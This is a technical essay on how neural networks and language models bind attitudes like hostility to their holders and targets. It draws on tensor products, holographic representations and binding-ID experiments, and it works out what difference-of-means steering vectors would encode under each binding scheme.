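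Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Smolensky's earlier suggestion that a representation of coffee could be found by comparing "can with coffee" with "can without coffee". Smolensky expected a different result from "tree with coffee" and "tree without coffee", or from a man with and without coffee. Researchers now make steering vectors from contrasting pairs in much the same way. By analogy, a hostility vector made from scenes about landlords might differ from one made from scenes about siblings, with only a family resemblance between the two.

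Fodor and Pylyshyn object that a family resemblance is too weak to support reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference seems to need "slower than" to mean the same thing each time. That is a good objection to a theory of reasoning, but a steering vector can work even if the component is not identical in every context. Researchers can measure how much the component varies with the target by building hostility vectors from scenes with different targets and comparing them.

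### Holographic reduced representations

Plate wanted to bind vectors without making them longer. The method, circular convolution, starts from the same products as the tensor product but adds them up in groups. For two vectors a and p with n numbers each, the result also has n numbers:

tⱼ = Σₖ aₖ pⱼ₋ₖ

The positions run from 0 to n − 1 and wrap around, so position −1 means the last one. With two numbers, t₀ = a₀p₀ + a₁p₁ and t₁ = a₀p₁ + a₁p₀. In other words, convolution adds up each diagonal of the matrix. Applied to Ben and Cara, the three methods give these results:

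| Anna's attitudes | Sum | Tensor product (rows) | Circular convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to Ben, friendly to Cara | (2, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Friendly to Ben, hostile to Cara | (2, 2) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Hostile to Ben only | (2, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Friendly to Cara only | (0, 2) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Unlike the sum, convolution distinguishes the first two situations. But it gives the same vector for "hostile to Ben" as for "friendly to Cara", because it compresses four numbers into two. Plate makes such collisions unlikely by using vectors of n random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is typically in the hundreds or thousands.

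To recover Anna's attitude to Ben, the network convolves the stored vector with an approximate inverse of Ben's vector. The inverse keeps the first number of Ben's vector in place and reverses the order of the rest. The result is the vector for "hostile" plus noise, which grows with the number of bindings. The network therefore needs a second memory that contains a clean copy of every possible answer and returns the closest match.

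Convolution can store several bindings in little space because it stores them imprecisely. The vector contains enough information to recognize the right answer among the known ones, but not enough to rebuild it. In Plate's example, three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items amount to just under 60 bits, which a vector of 512 numbers can hold comfortably. Plate recommends the method for small, cohesive chunks, not for long lists.

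Shortening the vectors therefore introduces noise, requires an extra memory and restricts which vectors can be used. The activations of a trained language model need not look like random numbers, so Plate's results on accuracy may not carry over to them.

When vectors are random, a binding made by convolution has an expected dot product of zero with each of its parts, which is especially important for steering. The vector for "hostile to Ben" therefore resembles neither "hostile" nor "Ben", although a network can use either one to recover the other from it.

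### Binding by synchronous firing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde used timing instead of multiplication to bind nodes. In their model, active nodes fire in a repeating cycle, and two nodes are bound if they fire at the same moment in the cycle. To represent "John gave Mary Book1", the node for John fires with the node for the giver, the node for Mary with the node for the recipient, and the node for the book with the node for the object given, each pair at a different moment.

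The network draws inferences by passing this rhythm along. A connection from the recipient of a gift to the owner of an object makes the owner node fire in time with Mary, so the network represents that Mary owns the book. Another connection, from owning to being able to sell, lets it infer that Mary can sell the book. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds, both inferences take about 20 milliseconds, however many other rules the network contains.

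Binding by timing limits how many individuals a network can represent at once. If each pulse lasts 1 millisecond, a 10-millisecond cycle has room for ten moments, but Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven because real timing is noisy. Each individual uses only one moment, however many facts involve it, so a network can represent many facts about a few individuals. Shastri and Ajjanagadde regard this limit as realistic, since people also struggle to follow more than about seven individuals at once.

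The basic model also can't represent two temporary facts about the same relation. If Anna is hostile to Ben and Cara is hostile to Dan, the holder node would have to fire with both Anna and Cara, and nothing would show which of them was hostile to Ben. Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that allows several such facts.

### Why grouping is not enough

The Ben and Cara example left Anna out, because Anna was the only holder. Once the holder can vary, the representation has to mark who is the holder and who is the target, as well as group the elements of an attitude together. If the nodes for Anna, Ben and hostility all fired at the same moment, the network would fail the swap test.

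Marking roles without grouping the features that belong to the same proposition isn't enough either. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by activating features for loving, hating, John as agent, Mary as patient, Bill as agent and Sally as patient. The same features would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, because nothing shows whether Mary is loved or hated.

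More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would solve this, but the network would need almost as many of them as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

A tensor product can express order through the position of each factor. If Anna = (1, 0) and Ben = (0, 1), then Anna ⊗ Ben has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), while Ben ⊗ Anna has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Smolensky represents a two-place relation as a product of three vectors, here hostile ⊗ Anna ⊗ Ben. The product also keeps each pair together, so the network can add cases such as hostile ⊗ Cara ⊗ Dan without mixing up the pairs. However, if each factor has 100 numbers, the product has a million.

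Circular convolution gives the same result whichever vector comes first. Convolving Anna with Ben yields (0, 1) in either order, so the method needs explicit vectors for the roles. Plate uses frames, each of which is the sum of a label for the relation and a binding for each role. Writing ⊛ for circular convolution, the frame for Anna's hostility is:

hostile + holder ⊛ Anna + target ⊛ Ben

Swapping Anna and Ben now changes the vector. But adding a second frame, for Cara's friendliness to Dan, brings back Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem, because the sum no longer shows which target goes with which holder. Plate reduces the confusion by giving each relation its own role vectors, such as one for the target of hostility and another for the target of friendliness. Two cases of hostility would still get mixed up unless the network convolves each frame with a different vector before adding them.

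In Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model, each relation has a separate node for every role. If Anna is hostile to Ben, the node for Anna fires in synchrony with the node for the holder of hostility, and the node for Ben fires in synchrony with the node for its target. This distinguishes Anna's hostility toward Ben from Ben's hostility toward Anna. The model groups the two bindings only through the relation their role nodes belong to, so a second case of hostility is hard to represent at the same time because it needs the same nodes.

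### What a hostility vector would be on its own

If a model represented attitudes by simple addition, a hostility vector would be just the vector for "hostile", (1, 0) in the example. Nothing in such a representation encodes a target, so the hostility vector wouldn't either. Adding it would increase the total hostility, and any target would have to come from outside the sum.

With tensor products, the vector for "hostile" has the wrong size to be added to the bindings. The example's matrix has four numbers and the vector for "hostile" has only two. To add hostility to the matrix, a researcher has to multiply it by something first, and the choice determines the target:

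- Multiplying it by Ben's vector gives hostility to Ben.
- Multiplying it by Ben + Cara = (1, 1) gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which add hostility to both people. This is hostility to everyone in the scene, which differs from a mood without a target.
- Multiplying it by a vector for a role, such as "the person being addressed", gives hostility to whoever fills that role. This works only if the model binds attitudes to roles as well as to individuals.
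- Multiplying it by a vector perpendicular to everyone in the scene adds numbers to the matrix but doesn't change Anna's attitude to anyone present.

In a three-way product, the researcher would also have to choose a holder. A model that bound attitudes this way could still have a vector for hostility with no target, but it would have to keep that vector in a separate part of its activations, and later layers would have to bind it to someone. This resembles Mendelovici's account of moods, in which an unattached property becomes part of an emotion once it binds to an object.

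Holographic representations allow two very different answers, depending on where hostility appears in the formula. In Plate's frames, hostility is a label, which the network adds without binding it to anything. The bare vector for "hostile" is therefore one of the terms summed to make the frame, and it has the same number of dimensions as the frame. Adding more of it strengthens the hostility in Anna's frame, while the frame's bindings determine that Anna is the holder and Ben the target.

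But if the network convolves hostility directly with Ben, as in the table, the bare hostility vector is nearly perpendicular to the result. A probe along that vector would score close to zero even when Anna hated Ben. Steering with it wouldn't work well either. When the network looked up Anna's attitude to Ben, the added vector would turn into noise, and the clean-up memory would remove it unless it was strong enough to drown out the original attitude. To affect that attitude, the researcher would have to add hostile ⊛ Ben, which encodes a target.

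Probes and steering vectors both rely on simple vector operations, so this difference affects both. A projection is a dot product with a direction. Plate's *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations* describes the dot product as a potentially ideal way to compare complex structures with little computation, if the vectors encode those structures suitably. If a hostility direction detects hostility across many targets, the model probably doesn't store hostility only in convolved form. At least some of it must be in a form that a dot product can detect, such as a label or a tensor product with a component common to many targets.

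In the model based on timing, the node for hostility could be active without any person's node firing in time with the holder or target role. Shastri and Ajjanagadde interpret a similar case, in which only the giver role is filled, as "John gave someone something". By the same logic, hostility with neither role filled would mean that someone is hostile to someone. This meaning has a place for a target but doesn't identify who the target is.

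The vectors inside a language model have no firing rhythm, so timing can't bind them in this way. A shared tag could, which is the idea behind binding IDs. The tag is a vector added to the vectors for both a person and an attitude. A hostility vector that included Ben's tag would encode Ben as its target. If it had no tag, later layers would have to infer the target from the text.

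## How language models bind entities to attributes

Language models seem to use tags like these, at least for simple facts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found them by altering a model's activations while it answered questions about where people live. They call the tags binding IDs. Later studies have confirmed parts of their account and revised others. Almost all of this work concerns neutral attributes such as countries and drinks, so applying it to attitudes takes extra steps.

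### The capitals task

In the main task, the model reads a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer Bangkok. Its weights contain the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it learned during training. Bob's connection to Thailand appears only in the text, so the model has to store it in its activations.

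Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does so in four steps:

1. The model creates an abstract tag for each pair, such as 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The tag doesn't depend on which names or countries the text contains.
2. At each name, the model stores the name and the pair's tag.
3. At each country, it stores the country and the same pair's tag.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

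If this is right, the activation at "Thailand" contains only Thailand and a tag for the second pair, and doesn't identify Bob as the person who lives there. A different model might store "Bob lives here" at the same token and answer just as well, so we can't tell from the answers alone which method a model uses.

### Swapping activations between contexts

Feng and Steinhardt ran a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters on two contexts and copied activations from one into the other. For example, if the second context places Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan, the experiment replaces the activations at "France" in the first context with those at "Italy" in the second. They kept all other activations from the first context fixed, so later tokens in that context couldn't adjust to the change.

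After such a swap, the model placed Alice in Rome and still placed Bob in Bangkok. The copied activations came from a text in which Carol lived in Italy, but the model connected them to Alice, so they can't have encoded Carol as the resident. When Feng and Steinhardt copied the name's activations as well as the country's, the model answered correctly about the new person. For the person they had overwritten, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidate cities. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, which means that each item and its tag are stored at the item's own token, where a researcher can replace them without disturbing the rest.

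Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the tag is just the token's position in the text. The models in this study apply position information inside attention rather than adding it to the residual stream, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing its content. When they gradually swapped the positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model favoured whichever country seemed to come later, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias and call the main result position independence.

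The tag may still record the order in which the text introduced the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a low-dimensional subspace that mainly encodes order, and shows that changing activations in this subspace changes which attribute the model binds to which entity. The two findings are compatible if the model encodes the order in the activation as it processes the text, and that information stays there when a researcher moves the token.

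### Exchanging the tags

Feng and Steinhardt then asked what form the tags take. The simplest possibility is that the model adds a vector for the tag to a vector for the content:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_A(a, k), the activation for attribute a in pair number k, is the sum of f_A(a), which represents the attribute, and b_A(k), which represents the tag. Entity activations have the same form, with their own content and tag vectors.

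A researcher can't observe b_A(k) directly but can estimate the difference between two tags, Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out, and this difference of means isolated the change in tag rather than a trait.

Suppose activations had three numbers, two for the country and one for the tag. France in the first pair is (1, 0, 0) and Thailand in the second is (0, 1, 1), so Δ_A(1) = (0, 0, 1). Adding this to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The country numbers haven't changed, but Thailand now has tag 0, the same as Alice, so a model that matches tags will pair Alice with Thailand.

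The LLaMA model behaved as the formula predicts. The table gives its accuracy relative to the facts in the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both sides restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above in every condition, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction.

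If models store attitudes in the same way, they would represent hostility in pair k as f_A(hostile) + b_A(k). Even a steering vector that included the tag b_A(k) would not encode Ben himself, because the tag for the second pair would refer to whomever the text introduced second, which could be Ben in one story and the waiter in another.

### How general the tags are

Binding IDs from one task often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in a version of the capitals task with three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance (one in three). They then added IDs estimated from the same task or from others. Accuracy rose to 0.88 with IDs from the capitals task, 0.80 with IDs from a task about favourite foods, and 0.71 with IDs from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31. IDs from a version that listed all the names before any of the countries gave 0.87, so the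 mechanism doesn't depend on the name and the country being in the same sentence.

The tags also form a continuous space. Weighted sums of tags usually worked as tags too, provided that the two in use were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model answered at about chance. In tests on the Pythia and LLaMA families, exchanging tags was more effective in larger models.

The one clear exception was a multiple-choice task given to Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model. The prompt stated which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative" before presenting a film review. Copying activations between two contexts at the end of each option, where the text was identical, was almost enough to switch the model's answers, so those activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It matters for steering because it shows that a model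 can store the identity of one item at another item's token. A model that did this with attitudes could store Ben's name at the word "despises", and a vector built from that activation might contain his name.

An appendix extends the method to three terms, with sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." Exchanging one set of tags again reduced accuracy to 0.03 or less, and exchanging two sets restored it to at least 0.99. Tracking who holds what kind of attitude toward which target also involves three terms. But in each of the appendix's tests, one term was the same in both sentences, so the model only had to keep two terms matched at a time.

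### Reading propositions from activations

If matching tags mark what belongs together, a researcher should be able to read facts directly from the activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that does this for short texts that each give two people's names, countries, jobs and favourite foods.

The method starts with an ordinary probe for each kind of item, which detects that a token represents, say, Laura or Italy. To decide who lives in Italy, it compares the tags. Feng and colleagues first removed the binding information by moving the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess. They then looked for small changes to a name and an attribute that together restored the correct answer. The top 50 dimensions they found, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange bindings. Projecting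 two activations into this subspace and taking a weighted dot product gives a similarity score:

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

Z_s and Z_t are the two activations, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains their weights. The probe assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score.

On texts built from templates, the probe recovered all six facts and nothing else in 97% of cases. It did so in 55% of cases when the same facts appeared in short stories and in 26% when they appeared in Spanish translations. Most of the failures were partial, since the average overlap between the recovered and true facts was 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish. The probe also worked when the model's answers were wrong. When prompts for the template texts began by telling the model to answer the opposite, the overlap was 0.99 for the probe and 0.49 for the model's answers to direct questions.

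The score is symmetric, so d(Anna, Ben) equals d(Ben, Anna). It can show that two items belong together but not which one is the holder. This doesn't matter for countries and jobs, because the kind of item determines the relation: if a name goes with a country, the person lives there. But if the text says that Anna despises Ben, both candidates are names, so the kind of item doesn't show who despises whom, and the probe would attach the contempt to one of them. Feng and colleagues say future work would have to add the binding of roles and fillers. With three people, the score also did not clearly separate the second from the third.

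Another test of gender stereotypes used texts that stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers to direct questions and the probe's readings were both more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, though the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect how the model binds attributes to people as well as how it answers. The same could happen with attitudes. A hostility vector that encodes no target might still repeatedly produce hostility towards the same kinds of people, because the model tends to bind hostility to them.

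### Three ways to find a bound entity

Looking up the right pair by its order works well when the text has only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine three methods.

Their design again copies an activation between prompts. The original prompt contains the pairs Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, and Tim and tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt contains Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, and Tim and tea, and asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the original. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

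| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | pie |

The positional mechanism corresponds roughly to binding IDs that encode order. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the item bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer's token and leads back to that token.

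The model needs the pointer when a question gives the later word and asks for the earlier one. In "Tim loves tea", attention can carry information about Tim forward to "tea", but not information about tea back to "Tim". If the question is who loves tea, there is nothing at "Tim" to match with "tea", so the model places a pointer to Tim at "tea" and follows it later. To check that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the answer to one, such as "cod", didn't occur in the other. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the first prompt into the second before retrieval, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

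The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the remaining errors fell on neighbouring groups. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the mixture in a formula for the score of group i:

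Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group i_P, and the curve is wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one group. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from assuming that every group is equally likely.

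Models might use the same mixture of mechanisms to bind attitudes. In "Anna despises Ben", finding the target (Ben) from the holder (Anna) is like finding tea from Tim, so it could use the lexical mechanism. Finding the holder from the target goes in the opposite direction and would need the reflexive mechanism. A model could therefore be better at one than the other. In a story with twenty characters, an unreliable positional signal could also make the model assign the hostility to someone introduced next to the intended target. Nobody in this line of work has tested either prediction, since all ten tasks use facts such as which box holds the medicine or who played the piano.

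### Lookbacks and characters' beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs, which are closer to attitudes. They gave models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and describe how it answers as a series of "lookbacks".

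In a lookback, the model copies the same reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored with the content the model may need later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to that token. In the capitals task, the payload would be Thailand, the address would be the tag stored with it, and the pointer would be Bob's tag in the question.

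Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and a language model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among items of its kind. It copies the IDs for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". One lookback uses these IDs to retrieve the drink's ordering ID, "second", and another uses that ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

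Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second story in which Carla came first and had tea. They copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activation contained the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the wrong drink for Carla in both stories. The activation at those layers contained only "the first drink", which in the original story was beer.

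Other stories state whether one character can see what the other does, for example that Bob can observe Carla but Carla can't observe Bob. Like hostility, observing is a directed relation between two people. The model seems to create a separate ID for it at the sentence that describes it, and a further lookback then gives Bob access to what Carla knows. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink when the activations of a sentence saying that a character can't see the other were replaced with those of a sentence saying that the character can.

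If a model represented "Anna despises Ben" in this way, the sentence would have an ID, which attention would use to retrieve a reference to Ben when Anna next spoke. The representation of hostility would not itself contain Ben. The evidence for this retrieval through a sentence ID is weaker. Prakash and colleagues switched observation on, but did not report swapping the observer and the observed. Because they used only two characters, they also couldn't establish exactly what the lookback retrieves, although the results are consistent with the observed character's ordering ID.

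### Several people at one token

In the examples so far, each token stores one entity or attribute with its tag. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can store attributes of several people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as honest, patient or nurturing. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait fairly well.

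The model used different directions for the current and previous characters. The weights for "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so a probe for patience trained only on current characters would give little information about the previous one. If hostility works like these traits, a direction found at the hostile character's own tokens may be specific to whoever the text is describing at that point. This applies only to the character who holds the trait, because none of the traits in the study had a target.

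The model also used the two kinds of information differently. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed the previous character's trait as stored at the current character's tokens, the edit had almost no effect on whether the model reported that anyone in the list was tall, although a probe could read the answer there. A related edit did affect whether the model reported that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, so the model used the stored information only to compare the characters.

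Bogdan and Lindsey also gave models the sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", then one that reversed the roles and replaced food with drinks. Most models did poorly when they had to say who did what with which item, though most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance on the combined sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, mostly succeeded. The test is easy to adapt to attitudes, since "Anna despises and Cara admires Ben" has the same structure. A weaker model might represent Ben as the target of both attitudes and still mix up who holds which.

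*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports similar evidence for objects that move between boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the final token. A model seems to store much of this information at earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed, so a vector taken from one position may not encode who is hostile to whom, even when the model can answer that question.

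### From attributes to targets

In most of these experiments, a word's role is clear from the kind of word it is. In a sentence about Alice living in France, for example, only Alice can be the resident. Gur-Arieh and colleagues even define their tasks so that each role has a separate set of entities. A model can therefore succeed by grouping the right items together, which would not be enough to pass the swap test.

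The additive formula could be extended to distinguish holders from targets. Entities and attributes already have different tag vectors, b_E(k) and b_A(k), so a model could also have one for holders and another for targets, similar to the role vectors in Plate's scheme. Anna would then be represented as f(Anna) + b_holder(0) and Ben as f(Ben) + b_target(0), and swapping their roles would change both representations. The original experiments don't show whether models do this. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* lists the effect of the relation itself, such as living somewhere or liking something, among the things it did not analyse.

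*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace arranged like a grid, in which one coordinate stands for the entity and the other for the relation. It reports that altering activations there changes the model's answers. The grid's structure is stable, but the position of the subspace varies between contexts. If the same is true of attitudes, a fixed steering vector could not pick out the same grid cell in every text.

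*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of holders and targets. It uses sentences about two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either could treat the other. It varies each person's role and place in the sentence independently and includes several constructions, so word order could not reveal the role. In all three models tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, a linear probe on the residual stream identified the roles almost perfectly, even for pairs of people absent from the probe's training data. This supports the presence claim more strongly than the earlier studies of who did what to whom.

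Dawlah and colleagues focused mainly on a small part of the residual stream called the workspace, which researchers can translate into words and might use to monitor a model's plans. The probe did worse on the workspace than on a random subspace of the same size. The workspace seemed to contain the concepts "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" without a usable record of who treated whom.

They also built a difference-of-means direction for each person's role, pointing from being acted upon to acting, then steered with it and measured whether the binding changed. Suppose the model's preference for naming the doctor as the one who gave treatment is +4 when the doctor did and −4 when the nurse did, a gap of 8. Steering that only makes the word "doctor" more likely might raise these to +6 and −2. The model would name the doctor more often, but the gap would still be 8, so the model would distinguish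 the two sentences as well as before. Steering that made the doctor the one who acts would raise the −4 much more than the +4, so the gap would shrink.

Steering shifted whom the model named in two of the three models, but it changed the gap no more than control directions did. One of these controls was the role direction of someone who wasn't in the sentence. So even a vector built to represent a role changed the model's reports about roles without changing how the model assigned them.

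Treating a patient isn't an attitude, and none of these studies swaps tags between two possible targets. A small extension of the capitals task would do this. A researcher would give a model a text in which Anna despises Ben and Cara admires Dan, then swap the tags of Ben and Dan. If the model then answers that Anna despises Dan, it stores targets with binding IDs. The researcher could next add a hostility vector and have the model continue the story. If Anna's increased hostility also moved from Ben to Dan, the tags would be supplying the target and the vector would be supplying only the hostility. The test should use names that weren't used to estimate the tags, a precaution that *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) takes.

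## What averaging over examples keeps and discards

Researchers usually build a hostility vector by averaging over many examples, so it contains only what survives the averaging. If a model links an attitude to its target by adding a tag, the target cancels out. If it multiplies the attitude by the target, the vector keeps an average of the examples' targets. The two derivations below are original, not findings from a study, and apply Feng and Steinhardt's formula for binding IDs and Smolensky's tensor products to the difference of means.

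### The target under two codes

Suppose a researcher collects N pairs of scenes. In each pair, Anna is hostile to someone in one scene and friendly to the same person in the other, and nothing else differs. With additive binding, the activation at the word for the attitude is a vector for the attitude plus a tag b(kᵢ), which links it to the target in pair i. The difference of means is then:

v = (1/N) Σ [(f(hostile) + b(kᵢ)) − (f(friendly) + b(kᵢ))] = f(hostile) − f(friendly)

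The tag cancels within every pair, whichever tag it is. Let hostile be (1, 0, 0) and friendly be (0, 1, 0), with the third number holding the tag. If Ben's tag is 1, a pair of scenes about Ben gives the vector (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 0), where the tag has canceled to 0. In a new scene, Anna is friendly to Cara, who has tag 1 there. Adding the vector gives (0, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 0) = (1, 0, 1), so Anna is now hostile and the tag still refers to Cara.

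With a tensor code, the activation is the product of the attitude's vector and the target's vector xᵢ. The difference of means becomes:

v = (1/N) Σ (hostile ⊗ xᵢ − friendly ⊗ xᵢ) = (hostile − friendly) ⊗ x̄

Here x̄ is the average of the target vectors. Subtracting the friendly scene doesn't remove the target, because the target multiplies whatever is left.

As before, let hostile = (1, 0), friendly = (0, 1), Ben = (1, 0) and Cara = (0, 1). The attitude part of the vector is (1, −1), which means more hostility and less friendliness. Multiplying the matrix v by a person's vector p gives (1, −1) times the dot product x̄ · p, so this dot product measures how strongly steering changes Anna's attitude to that person:

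| Targets in the examples | Average target x̄ | Effect on attitude to Ben | Effect on attitude to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben in three quarters of the pairs | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ben only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both equally often, if Cara = (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Anna is friendly to both Ben and Cara, so the matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The vector from examples about Ben alone has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding it to the matrix gives rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Anna is hostile to Ben but still friendly to Cara. The vector from examples about both people has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Adding it to the original matrix at twice the strength gives rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so Anna is hostile to both.

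In the last row of the table, the targets cancel and the vector disappears. Nearly the same thing happens if a model represents people by vectors in random directions. With M perpendicular targets of length 1, all equally common, the effect on each is 1/M, or 0.01 for 100 people. Researchers often rescale a steering vector to a fixed length, which would raise the effect to 1/√M, or 0.1. With this representation, adding more people to the examples weakens the hostility toward each one.

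Real representations of people probably have something in common, though. Suppose each person's vector is c + dᵢ, where c represents being a person and dᵢ represents the individual. With enough varied examples, the individual parts average out and x̄ approaches c. The steering vector is then (hostile − friendly) ⊗ c, which makes Anna hostile to everyone, including people who never appeared in the examples. In a scene that contains only people, her hostility would look like a mood.

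When the network convolves hostility directly with its target, Plate's circular convolution gives the same result as the tensor product, with ⊛ in place of ⊗. The additive result applies instead when hostility is only a label added to a frame.

### How the predictions differ

The two codes make different predictions about vectors that researchers could build today:

| Test | Additive tags | Tensor product |
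|---|---|---|
| Compare a vector from scenes about Ben with one from scenes about Cara | They are identical | They are as similar as the vectors for Ben and Cara |
| Add the vector from Ben's scenes to a scene with Cara but not Ben | Anna becomes hostile to Cara | Nothing happens if Ben and Cara are perpendicular |
| Build the vector from more varied targets | The vector stays the same | The effect spreads over more people, or becomes hostility to people in general |

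The researcher can make the comparison in the first row without having the model write anything. The cosine between (hostile − friendly) ⊗ Ben and (hostile − friendly) ⊗ Cara equals the cosine between Ben and Cara. If Cara's vector were (0.6, 0.8), this cosine would be 0.6, compared with 1 if the tags were additive. Real vectors contain noise, so the researcher should compare the result with the cosine between two vectors built from separate halves of Ben's scenes.

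A low cosine could also mean that the hostility itself differs with its target, as Smolensky's coffee example would suggest. Swapping only the names Ben and Cara in the same scenes would rule out this explanation. It would also limit the test to individual names, so groups and roles would need a separate comparison.

### What could defeat the derivations

Both derivations assume that the parts of an activation combine only by addition or multiplication. Language models also contain nonlinear steps, after which a tag may not cancel. Suppose a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and hostility contributes 3 and friendliness 1. With a tag of 0, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. With a tag of −2, hostility becomes 1 and friendliness becomes −1, which the layer replaces with 0, so the difference is 1. The average difference therefore depends on how often each tag occurs.

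A model could also use both codes, in separate parts of its activations. The difference of means would then contain f(hostile) − f(friendly) in one part and (hostile − friendly) ⊗ x̄ in the other. Steering would make Anna somewhat more hostile to anyone the context suggests and even more hostile to the people in the examples. This seems at least as likely as either code alone, and it would produce a cosine between the two extremes.

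The pairs may also be poorly matched. If 90% of the hostile examples but only 30% of the friendly ones concern landlords, and the code is additive, the steering vector will include 0.6 times the vector for "landlord". Unequal use of tags has a similar effect. If the target always comes second in the hostile scenes and first in the friendly ones, the steering vector will include b(1) − b(0), the difference that Feng and Steinhardt added to move a tag.

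In a tensor code, if Anna is always hostile to Ben in the hostile scenes and friendly to Cara in the friendly ones, the vector is hostile ⊗ Ben − friendly ⊗ Cara. Its hostile row is (1, 0) and its friendly row is (0, −1). Adding it to the scene where Anna likes them both gives (1, 0) and (1, 0), which represents Anna as both hostile and friendly to Ben and as having no attitude to Cara.

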